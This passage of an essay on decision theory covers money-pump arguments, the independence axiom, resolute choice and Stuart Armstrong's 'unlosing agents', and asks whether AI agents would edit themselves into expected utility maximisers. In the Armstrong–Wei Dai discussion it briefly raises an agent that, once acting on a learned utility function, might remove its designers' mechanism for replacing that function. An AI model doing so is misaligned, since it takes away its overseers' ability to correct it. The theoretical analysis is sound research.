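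3. If the number does come up, the broker offers to change the prize back to $1 million, for another $1. The agent now compares a sure million with the gamble, and it pays again.

If the agent had refused both offers, it would have had $1 million with a winning number and lost nothing with a losing one. Instead it has $999,998 or a loss of $1, so it is worse off however the draw turns out.

Gustafsson calls an agent naive if it picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow through. The plan to buy the gamble and keep it looked best before the draw, but the agent failed to foresee that it would abandon the plan if its number was drawn.

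### Foreseeing the later choice

A foresighted agent, which decision theorists also call a sophisticated chooser, would refuse the broker's first offer because it knows it would only buy the million back. So Gustafsson arranges the offers differently. This time the ticket's prize is the gamble from the start, and the agent knows that it can exchange the gamble for $1 million at no charge if the ticket wins. Before the draw, the broker offers to remove this option for $1.

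The agent reasons backwards. If its number came up, it would take the million, so leaving the exchange open amounts to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Paying the dollar to cancel it leaves a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, which the agent prefers, so it pays. But it could have had the same 10 per cent chance without paying, by leaving the exchange open and then turning it down.

The agent has paid to remove one of its own future options, without changing its preferences. An AI agent that can edit its code might not need the broker, because it could write a lock that refuses the exchange, but writing and checking the lock would still use resources. *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out that they are not immune on the usual definition, since they pay for something they could have kept for free, and the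 essay now includes a note accepting this. The dollar is still well spent, because the agent expects that without the lock its later self would make the exchange and leave it with a ticket it likes less.

This argument needs neither completeness nor transitivity. Gustafsson relies on those axioms to argue for the stronger form of independence that the 1944 theorem uses. That form also rules out an agent that prefers the million to the gamble but is indifferent between an 11 per cent chance of each. If the million is reduced by $1, this agent should still prefer the $999,999 to the gamble, but it should now prefer an 11 per cent chance of the gamble to an 11 per cent chance of $999,999. This is the Allais pattern again, so the broker can use the same offers.

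Allais's original two preferences don't determine how the agent compares the sure million with the gamble, so Gustafsson gives another arrangement for an agent with only those two preferences. A coin toss decides which lottery the agent holds. On heads it has the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and it would pay $2 to exchange this for the 10 per cent chance of $5 million. On tails it has Allais's lottery with the 1 per cent chance of nothing, and it would pay $2 to exchange this for a sure million. Before the toss, its overall chances are 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. These chances stay the same if it exchanges whichever way the coin lands. The agent can foresee paying $2 for no improvement, so it will pay $1 beforehand to block the exchanges.

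### Keeping to a plan

The theory of resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and keeps to it, comes from Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent holding the ticket that carries the gamble declines to pay for the lock. If its number comes up, it turns down the million and plays the gamble. It gets its 10 per cent chance of $5 million and pays nothing.

To become resolute, the agent has to change its decision rule. It can keep both of its preferences about risk, but while it is following a plan, those preferences no longer determine what it does at each step.

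*On The Independence Axiom* uses Peter Hammond's 1988 result to show what a resolute agent gives up. Hammond showed that independence follows from two conditions: dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to carry out the plans it makes, and consequentialism, which in decision theory requires an agent at any point to consider only what can still happen. A resolute agent satisfies dynamic consistency but violates consequentialism, since it plays the gamble because the gamble was part of the best plan before the draw. An agent can therefore avoid these losses either by satisfying independence or by keeping to its plans.

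### Giving up one of the preferences

The agent could instead change its preferences so that a utility function fits them. Under the scoring rule above, it can do this with a one-line edit that replaces w(p) with p. The gamble then scores 10/11 × 1.13, or about 1.03, and the sure million scores 1, so the edited agent gambles. It still prefers the 10 per cent chance of $5 million to the 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If the agent also lowers u($5 million) to 1.05, the edited agent instead takes the sure million and prefers the 11 per cent chance of $1 million.

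Both edits protect the agent from the broker, so the threat of loss doesn't favour one over the other. Each would also lead to choices that the present agent dislikes. An agent that replaces w(p) with p will turn down a guaranteed million for a gamble that has a 9 per cent chance of leaving the fund with nothing, even if it never meets a broker.

Binding itself or keeping to a plan is a much narrower change. Suppose the agent resolves to play the gamble in the draw, and does so. The next day, someone offers it a choice between the gamble and a sure million, with no draw beforehand, and it takes the million. It still prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. No utility function over money fits these choices, so the agent hasn't become an expected utility maximiser.

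In the earlier inequality, n × f > r + s, s is the harm that an agent expects from the way its edited self will choose. For a plan, s is almost zero, because the plan produces the result that the agent most wants by its present preferences. If planning also takes little effort, an agent that only wants to avoid the broker's fees has little reason to install a utility function.

### Choosing a whole policy at once

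In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong extends planning to everything an agent will ever do. He describes an "ultra choice", in which the agent compares the expected consequences of every possible map from inputs to outputs and chooses one. The agent has three policies for the ticket that carries the gamble.

| Policy | If the number comes up (11%) | Otherwise (89%) |
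|---|---|---|
| Pay for the lock | The gamble, less $1 | A loss of $1 |
| Decline the lock, accept the exchange | $1 million | Nothing |
| Decline the lock, refuse the exchange | The gamble | Nothing |

The agent ranks these as lotteries and picks its favourite, which is to decline the lock and refuse the exchange. Paying for the lock is worse in every case, so the agent never pays. It also doesn't need to resist temptation later, because it makes no later choice and only looks up the output that its policy assigns to the input.

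Independence restricts how an agent's preferences fit together, and an agent that chooses only once has no second choice that could conflict with the first. An ultra choice combines all of an agent's related decisions into one. Armstrong says that an agent making trillions of related decisions is under a lot of pressure to be an expected utility maximiser, but an agent making a single decision is under none.

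An agent may have too many policies to compare. If it can receive 100 different inputs and has two possible responses to each, it has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, more than a million trillion trillion. Armstrong accepts that real agents cannot look over their whole future in this way. They might approximate an ultra choice or simplify their past decisions into a utility function that fits those decisions, and he thinks their preferences about outcomes do not determine which they do. An agent that plans a month at a time still makes many separate choices over its life, so it again faces some of the pressure to become an expected utility maximiser.

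Armstrong expects this pressure to produce agents that are "isomorphic with" expected utility maximisers, meaning that their choices match a maximiser's whatever their internal workings. A policy chooser can match one within a single problem. For example, by playing the gamble, the fund manager acts as if v were below 10/11. But if the ticket paid $1 million whenever its number failed to come up, the agent would be choosing between Allais's original options, and its policy would be to take the million if the number did come up. Its choice with a winning number therefore depends on what it would have received with a losing one, which an agent maximising a utility function over money would ignore.

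### A couple who decide where to live

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical response to Gustafsson's book, cites an example by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents. Garrabrant treats a married couple, Alice and Bob, as one agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the offer and, because Bob will probably do so well, to Atlanta if he doesn't.

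This violates independence. The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but when they have an 80 per cent chance of California, they prefer Atlanta to Boston as the fallback. Suppose the California offer never comes and a broker proposes to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They refuse, because they still take into account the good chance Bob had of getting the offer.

Garrabrant calls agents like this updateless. After an observation, they still care about the possibilities it ruled out. In a comment reproduced in *On The Independence Axiom*, he says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes agents stop caring about those possibilities, and he calls expected utility maximisation "a mistake".

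One objection is that the couple's outcomes include more than where they live. If they care about fairness, moving to Atlanta after Bob had a good chance of California is a different outcome from moving there when he never had one, and a utility function that distinguishes the two can fit their choices. Gustafsson makes the same point about an example by the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children and would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. Gustafsson thinks she prefers a fair outcome to an unfair one, so her refusal to toss again need not involve any concern for what can no longer happen. Garrabrant assumes that no adequate compensation is available, which rules out the further objection that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston and leave them both better off.

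The couple can be described as violating independence over places or as satisfying it over places and chances together. Which description is right makes little difference to whether they should change. The broker gets nothing from them either way, so the threat of loss gives them no reason to change.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Resolute choice works only if the agent refuses an offer it would accept if it faced the offer afresh. Gustafsson asks how an agent could bring itself to do this. He finds six answers in the literature and thinks none of them successfully defends the agent's preferences.

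The simplest answer is that the agent acts against its preference. After its number is drawn, it prefers the million, but it plays the gamble because that was the plan. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, so it has no other reason to choose the gamble. A defender can reply that the agent did better by adopting the plan than by having no plan, but that comparison mattered before the draw, and the agent is now choosing between the gamble and the million.

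Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent's preference, so that it wants the gamble when its number comes up. Gustafsson replies, as he does to self-modification in general, that this concedes the case against the original preference. He also points out that rewriting a preference is an option the original set of choices didn't include. If we add it, we can attach a cost high enough to make the agent reject it.

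Gustafsson also says that an agent needs an additional option to make a plan it can't deviate from. Odysseus, for example, had a rope, so he could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast as well as untied. Gustafsson adds that people who make a plan can still depart from it. This is a fair point about people, but a program can delete the code that would accept the exchange. The serious objection for an AI agent is therefore that it has to give something up for the extra option.

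In two further versions, the agent values steadfastness, either because it has a second-order preference for keeping its plans or because it counts "the gamble, as planned" as a different outcome from "the gamble". Gustafsson argues that any concern for steadfastness belongs among the agent's ordinary preferences, and that it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for the plan have lapsed. In the mildest version, the agent should follow a plan unless it prefers to deviate. That can help an agent with preferential gaps, but it doesn't help the fund manager, who does prefer to deviate.

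*On Money-Pump Arguments* replies that this whole case relies on a principle that resolute agents reject. The principle, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. An updateless agent denies this, and so does anyone who evaluates whole policies. The principle is plausible, but it is so close to the point in dispute that it will mostly persuade people who already doubt resolute choice.

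*On The Independence Axiom* offers another reply, based on an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. This agent has a single, unchanging preference about its whole trajectory, so it neither acts against that preference nor has to revise it. Readers objected that when gains compound, the agent chooses exactly as if it maximised the expected logarithm of its wealth, and so satisfies independence. The essay's author answered that the two kinds of agent differ when gains add up instead of compounding. But as another reader noted, sticking to a plan proves nothing unless the agent would have chosen differently had it reconsidered, and the essay gives no example in which the growth maximiser would.

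Gustafsson's strongest point applies to the agent after the draw, but the agent decides whether to modify itself before the draw. At that stage it prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so it wants its later self to play the gamble. This gives it a reason to build a later self that keeps to plans, even if a philosopher would call that later self irrational. Whether it does so depends on the resources the change needs, how reliably it can make the change, and whether it foresees the draw. If an offer comes as a surprise, the agent has no plan to keep. Garrabrant's couple could still work out what they would have planned in advance, but that takes effort and they could get it wrong.

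### What the agent cares about

In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks more generally whether an argument from sequences of choices can support expected utility maximisation as a rule for every agent, whatever it wants. The usual argument has two steps, and he finds a difficulty in each.

The first step uses the 1944 theorem, which requires preferences over all lotteries on outcomes. If Alice and Bob care about the chances they had, one of their outcomes is "Atlanta, after an 80 per cent chance of California". A lottery that yields this outcome for certain makes no sense, because if Atlanta is certain, there is no chance of California. Schwarz sees no good reason to think that agents have preferences about such lotteries. Without these preferences, Alice and Bob violate the axioms, but the violation may never affect a choice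 that could leave them worse off.

The second step is the claim that violating the axioms leads to avoidable losses. The decision problems used to show this produce losses only if the same outcome appears in several places. In the fund manager's draw, for example, the agent gets nothing if its number fails to come up, and also if it plays the gamble and loses. An agent that would be bitterly disappointed to lose after passing up a certain million doesn't regard these as the same outcome. Thornley uses this possibility to defend independence, because the disappointed agent's choices then don't violate the axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if any feeling or circumstance can count as part of an outcome, no behaviour can violate the axiom.

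Schwarz tentatively suggests a repair. Philosophers often test a general decision rule on an agent with very simple desires. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about which boxes of money to take, they stipulate that the chooser wants only money, and if a rule fails there, they reject it for everyone. Schwarz's repair likewise uses an agent that wants only as much money as possible. If its preferences over monetary lotteries satisfy the axioms, the theorem supplies a utility function, which for an agent this simple arguably represents what it wants. If it doesn't rank lotteries by expected utility, it must violate an axiom, and somebody can construct choices in which it loses money that it could have kept, so its rule is a bad one for an agent that wants only money. Any correct general rule must therefore agree with expected utility in this case, and expected utility is plausibly the simplest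 rule that does.

Schwarz asks whether anyone has worked this out in detail. Even if someone has, the appeal to simplicity would matter more to a philosopher looking for one rule for all agents than to an AI agent deciding whether to edit itself, because the AI agent only needs a rule that suits its own goals. The repair also uses the sequential arguments, so an agent that wants only money could still avoid the conclusion by keeping to its plans. If the fund manager cared only about the balance, took each decision as it came and could not easily bind itself to a plan, the argument would fully apply to it.

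## An agent that settles its preferences only when a choice demands it

The booking agent could not decide which of its circular preferences to reverse, because its preferences among the possible repairs were circular too. It could instead wait and settle a preference only when a choice depends on it. Stuart Armstrong's *Model of unlosing agents* (2014) describes an agent of this kind, which he calls an unlosing agent. It starts with whatever untidy preferences it has and never repairs them in advance, yet the choices it has made so far always fit some utility function.

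Armstrong first put the idea more loosely. An agent with many incomplete and circular preferences, like a person's, follows the rule "don't lose pointlessly", where a pointless loss brings neither a benefit nor any chance of one. If its preferences over three cities are circular, it might drive from the first to the second and on to the third, then stay there because driving back to the first would be pointless. The agent's final city therefore depends on where it started, which may seem ridiculous. Armstrong answers that only something outside the preferences can break a circle, and that a person who writes down a utility function in advance also has to rely on something outside their preferences, such as a passing mood.

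### The algorithm

Some readers doubted that an unlosing agent could exist, so Armstrong gave a model of one. He offers it as an existence proof and doesn't recommend building an agent this way. The agent keeps track of three things:

- D is the set of all the decisions it has made.
- U is the set of all utility functions compatible with D. A function is compatible if an expected utility maximiser with that function would have made every choice the agent has made so far.
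- P is the agent's present set of preferences, which may be circular or incomplete and may violate independence.

At the start D is empty, so U is infinitely large. When a new decision comes up, the agent takes four steps.

1. It finds the options that would leave at least one function in U, and discards the others.
2. Among the remaining options, it picks the one that conflicts least with P.
3. It acts on that choice and adds it to D. It removes from U every function whose maximiser would have chosen differently, and changes P to fit.
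4. It carries on until the next decision.

The second step requires a way to measure conflict with P. Armstrong doesn't settle on one, but suggests choosing whatever takes the least work to remove circular preferences and violations of independence. There may be no ideal measure. In a summary of a longer investigation, the pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) uses seven criteria to compare two methods of making inconsistent preferences consistent, and reports that two of the criteria are incompatible.

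The designer also has to decide which functions U contains at the start. Armstrong wants to exclude "really stupid utilities", such as one that assigns high utility to losing money to people called Rob at a particular second on alternate Wednesdays when the stock market is up. Excluding such functions matters because if U includes functions that rate one exact history above all others, as in Shah's objection, the first step rules nothing out. Armstrong suggests starting with the categories that people naturally express preferences between.

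### Why U never becomes empty

The proof is by induction on the agent's decisions. Suppose U contains at least one function u before a decision. A maximiser of u would choose some option from the menu. If the agent chose that option, u would still be compatible with everything it had done, so u would stay in U. At least one option therefore survives the first step. The agent only takes options that survive, so U still contains at least one function afterwards. Since U had members at the start, it has members after every decision.

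The agent has therefore behaved so far exactly as a maximiser of any function still in U would have, so an observer who sees only the record of its choices cannot tell it apart from such a maximiser.

The proof assumes that each menu has a best option according to u, which is true of any finite menu. It also covers only a finite number of decisions. Bales's agent, for example, would pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of a terrible outcome. After any finite number of these payments, some utility function makes the outcome bad enough to justify them all. No single function justifies paying at every probability, because the penny is worth more than avoiding a small enough chance of the outcome. The agent could therefore violate continuity without ever emptying U, since it will never face every probability.

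### The same three cities in two orders

The booking agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we ignore price and ties, its utility function could rank the cities in six ways. Suppose the agent follows P whenever a compatible option allows it to, and the company first asks it to choose between Cardiff and Bangkok.

| Offer | Choice | Rankings still in U, best city first |
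|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | All six |
| Cardiff or Bangkok | Cardiff | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam; Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok; Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok |
| Bangkok or Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam |
| Amsterdam or Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam |

The agent would have taken Amsterdam at the last offer if it had followed P. But no remaining ranking puts Amsterdam above Cardiff, so the agent takes Cardiff and drops its old preference. In another case, the same agent starts with Amsterdam and Cardiff.

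| Offer | Choice | Rankings still in U, best city first |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | All six |
| Amsterdam or Cardiff | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff; Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok; Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff |
| Cardiff or Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok |
| Bangkok or Amsterdam | Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok |

Amsterdam is the agent's worst city in the first case and its best in the second, although the agent begins with the same preferences and faces the same three pairs. The agent always reverses whichever preference comes up last. The three pairs can come up in six orders, which lead to three final rankings, each keeping two of the original preferences and reversing one. The agent never arrives at the other three possible rankings, which would reverse two.

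*Agents that don't become maximisers*, an essay about agents that aim for a set range, notes that there are eight ways to choose one option from each of three pairs, and that two of the eight are circular. The unlosing agent's rule excludes only those two. P and the order of the offers determine which of the other six the agent ends up with.

This agent pays the broker $2, at $1 a trade, and ends with Bangkok, just like an agent that never goes back to a city it has given up. But this agent's preferences have changed along the way, so by its new ranking it has paid $2 to get from its worst city to its best.

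### Pairs that nobody offers

If the company only ever offers a choice between Cardiff and Bangkok, three rankings stay in U. All three put Cardiff above Bangkok but differ in where they place Amsterdam, and the agent never has to decide between them. If the company offers any two of the three pairs, only one ranking remains. Because the agent's preferences are circular, its choices from any two pairs form a chain, which determines how it ranks the third pair even though it has never faced that choice.

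Suppose the agent has already ranked Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, and a fourth city, Dublin, becomes available. Dublin could go in any of four places in the ranking. If the agent chooses it over Bangkok, two rankings remain, one with Dublin first and one with Dublin just below Cardiff. Both put Dublin above Amsterdam, so the agent is no longer free to choose Amsterdam over Dublin. It can still go either way between Dublin and Cardiff, and it needn't decide unless somebody offers it that choice.

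Decision analysts use the same distinction when they advise people who have stated only some of their preferences. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012) takes the set of all functions compatible with what the person has said. It counts one option as "necessarily" preferred to another if the first is at least as good according to every function in the set, and "possibly" preferred if it is at least as good according to at least one. In those terms, the booking agent necessarily prefers Dublin to Amsterdam, while Dublin and Cardiff are each possibly preferred to the other. An analyst might leave that question open while the person thinks about it, but an unlosing agent that gets the offer has to choose, and the choice binds it from then on.

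### Is the rule stricter than it needs to be?

Armstrong proposed that an agent which doesn't lose pointlessly makes decisions equivalent to those of an agent with a utility function, whether or not it contains one. He presented the unlosing agent as a correction to a common reading of the expected utility theorem, which is that an agent without a utility function will lose pointlessly.

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputes a claim that both versions rely on. He reviews the results called coherence theorems and finds that none states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Keeping U non-empty is one way to avoid losses, but a weaker condition may therefore be enough. Thornley offers his Caprice Rule as such a condition for agents with preferential gaps.

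The stricter rule stops the fund manager with the Allais preferences from acting on both of them. Suppose it is an unlosing agent and first takes $1 million for certain over the gamble. Every function left in U then gives $1 million a utility above 10/11 of the utility of $5 million. When the agent later compares a 10 per cent chance of $5 million with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, the second has the higher expected utility under all those functions, so the agent takes it despite preferring the first. If the offers had come in the opposite order, it would have taken the 10 per cent chance and then had to turn down the guaranteed $1 million. A resolute agent could have kept both preferences and still paid the broker nothing.

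One reader of Armstrong's first version similarly objected that an agent can avoid sure losses just by following the principle of not accepting bets that are sure to lose, which is weaker than independence. Armstrong replied that an active investor who deviates from independence can lose money in the markets unless they pay very close attention. That is plausible for someone who trades all day, but it makes the case for independence depend on how often the agent trades. Armstrong accepted the reader's other point, that an agent doesn't need complete preferences ahead of time.

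### How the agent comes to resemble a maximiser

A ranking of cities contains much less information than a utility function. If Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, and the agent has settled on Bangkok as its second choice, Bangkok's utility could still be any number between 0 and 1. Each choice between lotteries narrows that range.

1. The company offers Bangkok for certain or a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam. The agent takes Bangkok, so Bangkok's utility is above 0.5.
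2. The company offers Bangkok for certain or a 75 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The agent takes the lottery, so Bangkok's utility is below 0.75.

If the company now offers a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff against Bangkok, Bangkok has the higher expected utility under every function in U. If it offered a 60 per cent chance instead, the agent could still choose either option. Each time the agent chooses on an offer at the middle of the range, the range halves, so after ten such choices it is about a thousandth wide. An observer could then predict nearly all of the agent's choices among lotteries over these cities by treating it as a maximiser with a fixed utility function. However, the range never shrinks to a single number, and if all the offers concern conferences, the agent's preferences about staff training don't change.

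Armstrong similarly concludes that the more choices an unlosing agent faces, and the more varied they are, the more it resembles an expected utility maximiser. He suggests thinking of a maximiser as an unlosing agent that has already faced every imaginable choice between every possible lottery. No actual agent will face all of those choices, and facing a million identical ones would bring it no closer to being a maximiser than facing one.

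### Memory, speed and predictability

Armstrong doesn't think either design is better at avoiding loss, so he compares them on practical grounds. The unlosing agent may have to review all its past decisions before each new choice, so it needs to store them. A maximiser only has to apply its utility function, which could be much faster.

A maximiser is easier to predict than an unlosing agent if its utility function is easy to understand. Armstrong thinks the reverse is true when the function is hard to understand, presumably because the unlosing agent's rough starting preferences are a simpler guide to what it will do next. Over very long periods, he expects the maximiser to be more predictable, because the unlosing agent's preferences would by then depend on a long history of offers that nobody could have foreseen.

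Armstrong sees two further advantages in the unlosing agent. A small change to its preferences should alter its decisions less than a small change to a utility function would alter a maximiser's. It also copes better with moral uncertainty, although the morality it ends up with will depend more on circumstances. The designer of a maximiser has to devise the whole utility function at the start, whereas the designer of an unlosing agent can begin with flawed preferences and leave most of the work until later. Armstrong thinks the first approach appeals more to philosophers and mathematicians, and that the second might appeal more to engineers.

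The memory problem could eventually lead an unlosing agent to install a utility function. An agent that reviews its whole record before each decision looks up past decisions about 500,000 times over its first thousand decisions, and about half a trillion trillion times over a trillion. *Closest stable alternative preferences* contrasts an agent that makes one decision with an agent that makes trillions. In it, Armstrong suggests that an agent with limited resources might wait until the record becomes too large to consult easily and then simplify it into a compatible utility function. He expects limits on storage, computing power and foresight to affect agents differently, so agents with the same starting preferences could end up with different stable ones.

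This gives the agent a reason to change that doesn't involve brokers. In the inequality n × f > r + s, f would be the computing time the agent saves on each decision, and n the number of decisions it expects to make. The harm s would come from the questions that U had left open. A single function settles all of them at once, and the agent would have to act on those answers even where they conflicted with P.

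But the agent may have an easier alternative. Each choice of one lottery over another gives an inequality between two expected utilities, and many of these inequalities become redundant. In the Bangkok example, the agent can forget every offer except the two that set the present limits of the range. To check a new option, it has to find out whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution, which a computer can do by linear programming, a standard method. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses linear programs to work out the necessary and possible preferences for every pair of options. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, but an unlosing agent needs to check only the options on the present menu. If it deals with a few outcomes, it could keep U in this shortened form and never pick a single function. With millions of outcomes, the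 list of inequalities could become too long, and simplifying would be more attractive.

### Paying $2 for nothing

The proof guarantees that the agent's record fits some utility function, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent did well. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a reader who posts under the name Unnamed gives an example. Put in terms of the three cities, it compares these options:

- Option 1: somebody assigns the agent one of the cities at random.
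- Option 2: somebody assigns it a city at random and then gives it two chances to pay $1 and switch, from Cardiff to Amsterdam, from Amsterdam to Bangkok, or from Bangkok to Cardiff.
- Option 3: somebody takes $2 from the agent and assigns it a city at random.

Option 2 should be at least as good as option 1, since the agent can always refuse to switch. But an unlosing agent with circular preferences pays to switch both times. It ends with Bangkok if it starts with Cardiff, Cardiff if it starts with Amsterdam, and Amsterdam if it starts with Bangkok. Each city is still equally likely and the agent is $2 poorer, so option 2 gives the same result as option 3.

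Nobody could find the mistake by examining the agent's record. If it started with Cardiff, its choices fit a ranking with Bangkok first and Cardiff last, and by that ranking it sensibly paid $2 to move from the worst city to the best. Its choices from either of the other two starting cities also make sense, but under different rankings. The loss appears only when we consider all three starting cities together, before anyone has assigned one.

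Suppose the agent values its favourite city at $6, its second at $3 and its last at nothing. The table gives the average value of three plans for option 2 under each ranking the agent might end up with.

| Plan | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for both switches | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Refuse both | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Pay only as needed to reach Cardiff | $5 | −$1 | $2 |

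Whichever ranking the agent later adopts, it does better by refusing both switches than by paying for both. It could do better still by adopting the first ranking in advance and paying to get to Cardiff, but this is better only according to that ranking.

Armstrong replies that if the agent had to choose between option 1 and option 3, it would take option 1. All three rankings put option 1 above option 3, so choosing option 3 would leave U empty. He concludes that some ways of resolving a circle are better than others and concedes that the example is "a good argument to break circles early, rather than late". Alex Mennen, another participant, objects that the agent has still taken one lottery when a strictly better one was available. Armstrong answers that a forward-looking unlosing agent could break the circle at the beginning. Mennen responds that such an agent would then satisfy the axioms.

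They agree about more than the exchange suggests. An agent that foresees option 2 has a reason to settle its preferences about these three cities before it learns which one it has, but no such reason to settle its preferences about other cities. It could also protect itself without ranking the cities, by planning to refuse both switches. An agent that doesn't foresee the offers can't settle its preferences in time.

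Armstrong had already suggested that an unlosing agent might adjust its preferences to the future it expects. He applied this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number is so large that paying may still have the higher expected utility. Armstrong says that an agent which expects a few thousand such threats could refuse them all, while one that sees a significant risk of facing them repeatedly would decide to pay. A reader pointed out that an agent paying every time would soon run out of money, unless it was so rich that $5 hardly mattered, in which case it might as well pay a single mugger too. The example may therefore not work, but it illustrates an agent whose preferences depend on how many choices it expects to face.

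### One function here and another there

Mennen objects more generally that an agent that could end up maximising either of two utility functions is not an expected utility maximiser. Suppose U still contains both u, which ranks Cardiff above Bangkok, and v, which ranks Bangkok above Cardiff. In one circumstance, the agent chooses between Cardiff and Bangkok. In another, it chooses between a coin toss for Cardiff or Amsterdam and a coin toss for Bangkok or Amsterdam. If it would follow u in the first circumstance and v in the second, it would choose Cardiff in the first and the coin toss for Bangkok or Amsterdam in the second. That violates independence, because the second choice is the first with the same chance of Amsterdam mixed into both options.

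The agent would never make both choices. Whichever it made first would remove either u or v from U, and it would then make the other choice consistently. The violation lies in what it would have done if the other choice had come first. Mennen makes the same point about transitivity. An agent that has not yet chosen anything would take Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam or Amsterdam over Cardiff, depending on which pair it was offered first. He thinks this is "still pretty bad" even if nobody can get it to make all three choices.

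Armstrong replies that the agent is equivalent to a maximiser whose utility function nobody has determined in advance. Mennen counters that maximising any particular function directly serves that function better than possibly maximising a different one. Armstrong also compares the agent to an AI that learns its values from its programmer, valuing cake if the programmer says "cake" and death if the programmer says "death". One can describe this AI as choosing between two functions, or as having a single function that treats what the programmer said as part of the outcome. The second description restores a fixed utility function, but it seems forced when the order of a broker's offers decides what the agent prefers.

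Armstrong then asks whether the axioms should apply to all possible decisions or only to those an agent actually faces. He sees no need to assume they apply to all of them if rationality is a matter of doing well in practice. He adds that an agent with no preference between two outcomes it knows are impossible has no reason to develop one.

If an expected utility maximiser must also match a fixed function in the choices it would have made under other circumstances, Mennen is right that the unlosing agent isn't one, but that doesn't settle whether the agent should mind. Unnamed's example shows that those other circumstances can matter when the agent knows beforehand that a random event will decide which offers it gets. It can then compare its plans across all the possibilities and find that one plan wastes $2. If the agent never had a chance to make that comparison, the different choice it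 would have made under other circumstances hasn't led it to waste anything.

### Winning and the appearance of losing

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, objects to the design's aim. "Rationality should be about winning, not avoiding the appearance of losing", he writes in reply to Armstrong. An agent can avoid the appearance of losing just by looking consistent, but to win it has to find the right utility function and maximise it. Dai doubts that an agent is likely to find that function by putting consistency with its past choices above everything else. He accepts that inconsistency is a sign that something is wrong, but he thinks consistency should come naturally from doing the right things and sees no point in pursuing it for its own sake.

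The objection is strongest when the agent makes an early mistake. Suppose the booking agent chooses Bangkok over Amsterdam because it wrongly believes that the hall in Amsterdam has no step-free access. Suppose also that its record contains only the names of the cities. After the agent learns the truth, every function in U still ranks Bangkok above Amsterdam, so it must keep choosing Bangkok. If the record included the agent's beliefs at the time, the agent could change its mind, but it would have to store and check more.

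Armstrong replies that we don't yet know the right utility function. Until somebody finds it, an unlosing agent can keep making decisions without being exploitable. He thinks the first AIs may be in this position. Wei Dai asks how the agent would then switch to the right function. They discuss the example of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The utility function produced by an unlosing procedure would match the one produced by extrapolation only by coincidence. Once the agent was acting on the first function, it might remove any mechanism its designers had built to replace that function.

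In response, Armstrong questions whether extrapolation has a single right answer. People would first have to decide how to extract a utility function from a person, resolve conflicts within that person and combine different people's preferences. The result would depend on those decisions, so it would be path-dependent as well. An unlosing procedure could make some of the decisions itself, which might help if people are better at describing how to settle such questions than at settling them. Wei Dai asks for a proof-of-concept design and for some advantage over an agent that learns its values using updateless decision theory. Armstrong doesn't supply a design. He says he wants to make approximate, practical ideas less likely to cause problems, whereas Wei Dai seems to want an idealised system to apply to the real world later.

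Armstrong largely concedes the risk of early mistakes. He says that requiring a value-learning agent to be unlosing may be too demanding, because it might lock in some early decisions, and that he is more interested in a "mainly unlosing" agent. Such an agent would sometimes act against its record and accept a pointless loss to correct a mistake. The booking agent, for instance, could start choosing Amsterdam, even though it had once paid $1 to move from there to Bangkok.

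## An agent that knows some outcomes are out of its reach

Armstrong made his remark about impossible outcomes in a reply to Mennen in August 2014. He asks what an agent would gain by satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if nobody can exploit it anyway. He says that applying the axioms to decisions the agent never faces would make them "a philosophical ideal rather than a practical tool".

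He thinks an AI would clearly want to make itself unlosing, but it is less clear that it would want to become an expected utility maximiser, and in some cases it clearly wouldn't. In his example, an agent with no preference between two outcomes it knows are impossible has no reason to form one, apart from "social signalling and similar".

The example is useful because the agent needs no other flaw. It can leave this gap open for ever even if it has no circular preferences, foresees all its choices correctly and can edit itself perfectly.

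### Multiplying by zero

Suppose the booking agent has settled its ranking of the three cities, with a utility of 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. The company's records also list two halls, the Corn Exchange and the Pier Pavilion, which developers have demolished. The agent has a preferential gap between the two halls and gives both a probability of zero whatever it does.

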